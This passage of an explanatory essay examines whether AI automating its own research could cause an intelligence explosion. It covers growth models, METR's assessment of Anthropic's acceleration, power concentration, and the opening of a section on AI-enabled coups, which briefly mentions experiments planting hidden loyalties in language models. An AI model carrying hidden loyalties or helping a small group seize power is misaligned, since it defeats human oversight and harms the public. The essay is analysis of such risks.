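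In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a wider economy. Their model has several research sectors, including software and hardware. Discoveries in one sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Automation strengthens both effects, and growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

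Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can be strong enough together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up progress in that sector by 0.6 per cent and in the other by 0.5 per cent. Software progress alone would fade, since 0.6 is below 1. But if both sectors improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough for growth to accelerate. For growth to accelerate in a larger network, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these effects, a single number for their combined strength, must exceed 1.

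In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. This counters the claim that hard tasks must prevent an explosion, but it does not show that automation will be fast enough. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research and relies on growth across the economy, which a company could hardly hide.

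Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) investigated this by giving agents research questions from unpublished conference papers and having the original authors review the results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the study, says the agents showed weaknesses in creativity and judgement, but he accepts that AI may soon overcome them.

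### Work that has to happen in order

Some delays, most obviously training runs that last months, would remain even if AI did all the work. With about four runs a year, a company progressing at ten times today's pace would need each run to deliver what now takes two and a half years. More efficient training, or improving a model without retraining it, might ease this constraint, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much.

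The growth equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of the research organisation Epoch AI adds a limit that depends on "parallelisation technology", the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. Either the number of researchers or the ability to use them all at once limits useful research effort, whichever is scarcer. If this ability grows as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore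 necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion in Trammell's model.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Progress could also speed up if each automated researcher had better judgement, even if there were no more of them.

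Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelisation improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. A frontier AI company could run this experiment now.

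### The broader sceptical case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research work AI does. He argued that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and that even automating the whole process need not speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion.

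Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same elsewhere. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI, but they will keep the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. He also says that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive, and warns that AI could worsen this if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

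The precedent is a good reason not to infer faster progress from the amount of code AI writes, but it is a weaker guide to AI research, where a company can measure many improvements directly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in late 2026 and found no major bottleneck so far.

Narayanan's human bottleneck is also partly a choice. He considers it a good thing because it keeps people in control, and he proposes that regulation target research loops that run without people, which implies that companies might be able to remove them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do from research that companies actually hand over, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed. If competition pushes companies to remove people as soon as they can, the bottleneck will last only as long as the technical obstacles or the rules do.

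Other sceptics question the strength of the feedback loop. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation puts the shortfall at less than a factor of two. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. But rising difficulty alone does not put r below 1.

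In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. The forecast comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could use a fixed pool of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that self-improvement would continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

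Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he is not sceptical of AI progress in general. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan either way. A one-in-ten chance within three years would be high for any other event that might overturn a political order.

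### Fast software, slow physical change

Some objections concern the effects of an intelligence explosion rather than whether one will happen. Trials, factories and supply chains take time, so AI software could make decades of progress in a year while most people's surroundings changed little. Slow economic growth would therefore not show that AI research was slow.

This delay would only partly protect against a company gaining political power. It would hold back a company that needed new factories or weapons, but not one that could rely on hacking, persuasion or better planning, which work through existing computers. The delay could even favour an attacker. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

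## Evidence on how far AI already speeds up its own development

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied Anthropic from the inside. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and said they would not be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3.

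METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks it held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

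### How METR measured the speed-up

METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models can be compared on one scale even if they took partly different tests. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains the method with invented numbers: if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled. METR estimated that the actual pace after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

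The estimated speed-up depends as much on the old pace as on the new one, and METR suspects that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. In Thomas's example, a rise of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times the old pace of 15, but if the normal pace was 20, the speed-up is only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

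METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 alongside Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of the newer models. An estimate based only on released models would therefore probably have understated the pace.

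METR, which had seen Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so the old pace includes the effect of that growth, and compute could have raised it only by growing faster. METR attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

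The 80 per cent figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, and it applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

One of those other causes might explain far more than METR allows. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best scores had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024. That year, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models. Hardly anyone attributed that earlier acceleration to AI coding agents,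 because the agents were still too weak.

Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend line before and after it. nostalgebraist argues that if AI-assisted research had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the industry should now be moving at four times its original pace, but each company seems to have doubled its speed only once. Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

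This is a good explanation of how the speed-up began, and it is consistent with METR's own account of late 2025. It is less convincing for 2026, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which a single late gain would not explain. However, the public cannot check why METR credits AI with most of the present speed-up, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

### What Anthropic withheld

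The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's main conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but METR was free to publish them and to disclose that dependence.

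METR says Anthropic made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a second reason, that the information is commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

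The safety reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of what makes research faster could help every other company accelerate. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders cannot tell why Anthropic removed any particular passage. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw everything were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

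METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the plan midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic had already given the public a milder account. In an August risk report, it described AI's speed-up of research as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied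 a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference is tiny, but Anthropic's own safety policy counts AI-driven progress as dramatically accelerated at 2. In early November, the company said in the filing for its share sale that it might soon meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

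In a May review, METR (2026) also criticized the previous edition, Anthropic's February risk report, for not adequately supporting its conclusion on automated research. The reviewers thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research was fully automated, and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### How staff can be 12 times as productive while progress only doubles

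Staff surveys have since produced much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't produce equal gains for the company.

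Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with progress that had only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from software, which is triple its old rate. If software had contributed two thirds of the old progress, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

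Speeding up software progress by a given factor requires increasing labour by a larger factor, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. On that assumption, if compute stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling software progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

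The faster a company makes discoveries, the sooner it uses up the easy ones. Companies used to compensate for the growing difficulty by hiring more researchers, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at this pace, the gain required from AI is about tenfold.

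Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak evidence. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If compute made up two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their estimate for OpenAI, the four-to-ninefold increase would become eight-to-27-fold. If labour made up two thirds, it would be about three-to-fivefold.

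Tenfold labour in this sense means that each researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and coding every day. That is much more demanding than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Someone who says that AI makes them 12 times as productive may mean something much looser, such as finishing 12 times as many small programs.

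Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised this problem about the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff that produced the fourfold estimate. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people spent answering it, and suggested leaving such surveys out if the company did not think they meant much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

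People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

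That result is now a poor guide to whether AI speeds up programming. The participants mostly used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. This was long before agents could work for hours on their own. By late 2026, the same organisation had concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. The earlier result still gives strong reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with the models that Anthropic's researchers now use.

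### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses measurements of code output rather than opinion. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

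A reader's comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR explains why such a count can mislead. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work that every useful piece of code requires, Amdahl's law implies that even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work limits output less than that, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation at least partly, since staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and fix long-postponed problems. The company also found that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

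Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show how quickly Claude improved at a task where a computer can measure success. They do not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was.

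Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

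Models' ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and had models suggest an alternative. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

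More recent measurements from Anthropic, dated September 2026, show that the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work will be no harder to hand over than the first quarter was. That assumption is generous, because companies normally start with the tasks that are easiest to delegate.

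OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This target is little evidence of how much AI speeds up OpenAI's work today. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so its doubling may not apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where the speedup could be larger or smaller.

### Faster research with people still in charge

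Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

A test outside the companies found similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI's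 tasks differ from training a frontier model, and Anthropic's staff have stronger models than the public does, but a model with these weaknesses would still need a person to supervise its research.

AI could still make those people much faster, and Cotra expects the effect to compound. Better models would speed up researchers more, which would bring still better models sooner, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR is more cautious but sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no major bottleneck, but that finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR is not confident in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

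The published trend is not yet enough to confirm that the effect compounds. METR's headline figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two average rates of progress, and either a single jump or a steady acceleration could produce it. METR has seen hints of steady acceleration, but the index covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum. It could therefore exaggerate progress on messier work, although METR notes that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

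Anthropic's supply of chips also grew throughout the period. METR ruled out that training compute had begun to grow faster, but not that its continued growth was contributing to progress. So far, Anthropic has doubled its pace while adding both chips and human researchers, but a software-driven explosion would have to keep accelerating without more of either.

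## How a lead in AI could become power over others

Power accumulation is the growth of an actor's ability to get its way when others resist, whether the actor is a person, a group, a company or a state. A lead in AI research might bring market share, wealth, capabilities that once belonged only to states, or political authority, but it does not automatically bring power over others. Discussions of AI and power often fail to distinguish between these possible gains.

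Market share gives a company influence over prices and over customers who cannot easily switch, but only while the customers stay. Wealth buys only what others are willing to sell, whereas state-like capabilities may not require anyone's consent. Stix and colleagues cite sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, which private companies could acquire without being subject to the elections and constitutional limits that restrain democratic states. A company that could break into any network might read a regulator's emails, even if its market share were small. No AI company has political authority, the recognised right to make rules that police and courts enforce. Money can influence the people who do, for example through political spending, and a small group might try to seize that authority with the help of AI, but neither follows directly from having the best model.

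### Undetected and unconstrained

Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate power both undetected and unconstrained. Outsiders may not see it happening if the company's gains come from software alone and it keeps its new models in house.

A company can accumulate power without constraint if the people who normally hold it back cannot keep up with it. These include regulators, workers and rivals, since firms that rely on human staff might lose in almost any industry the company chose to enter. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

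Either condition can hold without the other. METR's assessment made Anthropic's faster progress public, but publicity alone does not slow a company down. A secret lead might do little harm if a court could end it on the day it was discovered.

AI progress driven by software alone would also be harder to keep secret than it sounds. To run millions of AI researchers, a company would have to find new chips or divert some from paying customers, who might notice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These cloud providers know how many chips their customers use, though not necessarily how good the resulting models are.

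### What a three-month lag could mean

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and improve their software along the same path, but one is three months behind the other. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.6 times as good (2^(3/4.5)).

In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in those three months.

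| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 times |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 times |
| 12 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 times |
| 15 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 times |
| 17.2 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 15 times |

The final figure depends heavily on the exact date. At 17.0 months, the advantage is about 12 times.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, contains a similar toy model for whole economies. If output grows as e^(t²), an economy one unit of time ahead of another produces e^(2t+1) times as much. That is about 20 times as much at t = 1 and 150 times as much at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

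In the model, a 15-fold advantage in software means that the leader can run 15 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. This does not make the company 15 times as powerful, and a follower with 15 times the chips could match it. The example also leaves out copying. A real follower can hire the leader's staff, train on the output of its public models or steal its weights.

In the example, both developers have already automated all their research, and there is no limit on how short a doubling can get or how far progress can go. If improvements ran out, the follower would reach the same level three months later and the leader would lose its advantage. Most of the gap opens in the last few months, so the leader might have little time to use it.

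### From software to factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a lead could spread beyond software in the next stage, a technology explosion, in which AI systems doing research speed up science and engineering generally. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a thousandfold increase in research effort, or 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They think such a decade is more likely than not, because they expect AI's research capacity to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans.

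An industrial explosion could follow, meaning a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. Machines have so far needed people to work alongside them, which limits how much extra machines can add to output. If robots could do nearly all manual work, factories could build robots, chips and more factories with hardly any human labour.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the incentive with a robot that costs $100,000 and does a job with a salary of $50,000. Working almost around the clock, it would work about five times a person's hours and do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. The example assumes that the robot is as capable as the worker it replaces, but they compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

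A company or country that got this far first could try to make its lead permanent. It could sign exclusive deals for minerals and power-generation sites before others saw their value, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. It could build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear, and use its influence while it lasted to shape regulation in its favour.

The industrial part of this route is slow compared with the leads that companies now have. Even without permit delays, new power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, an unusually fast case, took ten months. Rivals four months behind a company would match its present software before its first factory opened, so the plan works only if the software gap keeps growing. Factories would also end the secrecy, and governments could refuse to permit them. MacAskill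 and Moorhouse reply that any country that waived its permits could soon have most of the world's industry, which would put pressure on other countries to do the same. That might weaken permits as a check on the company, but the country hosting the factories could seize the company's most valuable assets.

Deals and patents are quicker, but they are legal rights that have value only while sellers, patent offices and courts honour them. They therefore give a company little protection against a state determined to take them away.

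### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models follow the best closed models closely. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model lagged the world's best model by four months on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

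This test sets a low bar for open models. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models also do worse on tests their developers could not practise for. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

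None of these comparisons includes models that companies have not released. If a company kept a model in house for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a six-month lag between released models would mean an actual lead of a year.

Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 also turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. These skills are therefore spreading beyond the leading companies, which makes them harder to monopolise but also gives criminals access to them.

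Open weights only partly help others catch up with a leader, because the size of an AI workforce depends on chips as well as software. A university with a few hundred chips could not match a company running millions of copies of a model, even with the same model. Only other companies or states with a comparable supply of compute could match it.

So far, the leaders have had such rivals. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though the two companies count some sales differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). In late November, the newsletter writer Parekh gave their models the same score (*AI*, 2026). A commercial lead that reverses within a year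 is a poor basis for dominating others, but this one reversed at close to the ordinary pace of progress, so it is weak evidence that a follower could keep up during an intelligence explosion.

### Concentration in compute, revenue and investment

Few organisations have enough compute to be serious rivals. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of it is used for purposes other than frontier AI, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute then in operation. The share is probably still less than half when xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta are included.

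That share could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Once the two companies had most of the supply, they could keep growing at that rate only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

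Revenue is growing even faster than compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about seven times the two AI companies' annualised revenue, so the spending relies heavily on the profits of other businesses and on investors' expectations.

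### Who could refuse

This dependence on other people's money and equipment gives outsiders some leverage over the frontier companies. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, triple the figure a year earlier, but others owned most of the chips in them. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

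EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and 11 times its annualised revenue. To meet them, the company needs customers to keep buying and investors to keep investing. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), and customers can cut these fees by using Claude less.

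Investors' patience is also limited. PYMNTS calculated in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. The article also cites a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large AI infrastructure company to announce a spending cut within six months.

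However, a company's dependence on suppliers and customers restrains it only if they are prepared to use their leverage. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the investors in a $26 billion sale of non-voting Anthropic shares, so some of the company's most important suppliers profit from its growth and gain no vote over its decisions. A supplier might cut off a customer that stopped paying, but it has little reason to cut off one for becoming too powerful. Customers could also lose leverage if a company with a vast AI workforce could earn money in other industries by itself.

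States have stronger means. Data centres are large buildings at fixed addresses with enormous power connections, and executives live within reach of the police. A court can freeze accounts or order a shutdown, and the government can send officers to enforce it. The law also already requires companies to disclose some information. Anthropic had to publish detailed financial statements to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI, which is still private, has released only selected figures.

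Officials can use these powers in time only if they know what is happening, have legal grounds to act and want to act. A government that relies on a company's AI for defence may hesitate to switch it off. It may even want to protect the company's lead, because an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, as Chan and colleagues warn. They add that this prospect could lead rival states to threaten or take pre-emptive action, which would be a very dangerous way to check the leader's power.

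### When a lead lasts long enough to matter

A lead matters politically if it lasts long enough for its holder to gain something that rivals and governments cannot easily undo. How long that takes depends on the kind of power. Breaking into a network might take days. Buying up mineral rights or power sites would probably take months, and building an industrial base would take years.

One company would have enough time for the slower routes only if its progress kept accelerating, because at a steady pace a lead of a few months stays small. Its discoveries would also have to stay secret, and rivals with similar amounts of compute would have to automate their research later or less well. Suppliers and investors would have to keep supporting the company until it no longer needed them. Governments would have to find out too late or choose not to act.

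At the end of 2026, no company meets all of these conditions. The two leaders are roughly level, open models are less than a year behind the best models available to the public, and both leaders rely on other companies' chips and capital. A handful of companies could more plausibly stay well ahead of everyone else, since computing power is becoming more concentrated and they would not need to outrun each other. Hacking and persuasion face the weakest obstacles and might succeed during a lead of only a few weeks.

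## Seizing government with AI: the argument about coups

Nobody can overthrow a government alone. A general who plots against a president needs some soldiers to occupy buildings and others to stay in their barracks. Afterwards, the new ruler needs police officers, tax collectors, engineers and judges to keep working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone, and this limits what even a dictator can do.

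Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

That expectation matters as much as the loyalty. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes military coups as attempts to make every unit believe that the others have already changed sides. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most go along with whoever seems to be winning. A minority can therefore succeed if nobody contradicts its claim to have the army's support, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

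Rulers still need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because many parts of society were dissatisfied with it and it could not run the country well without their cooperation.

In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would replace these human supporters. No such coup has occurred. The argument that one could happen is based on the history of ordinary coups, experiments that planted hidden loyalties in language models, and reasoning about AI systems that do not exist yet.

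### Three ways to do without human supporters

Forethought's argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to take power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It also assumes that this AI could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledged that AI in April 2025 was far from having these abilities. They described three risk factors, each of which could make people's refusal to cooperate a weaker check on a coup.

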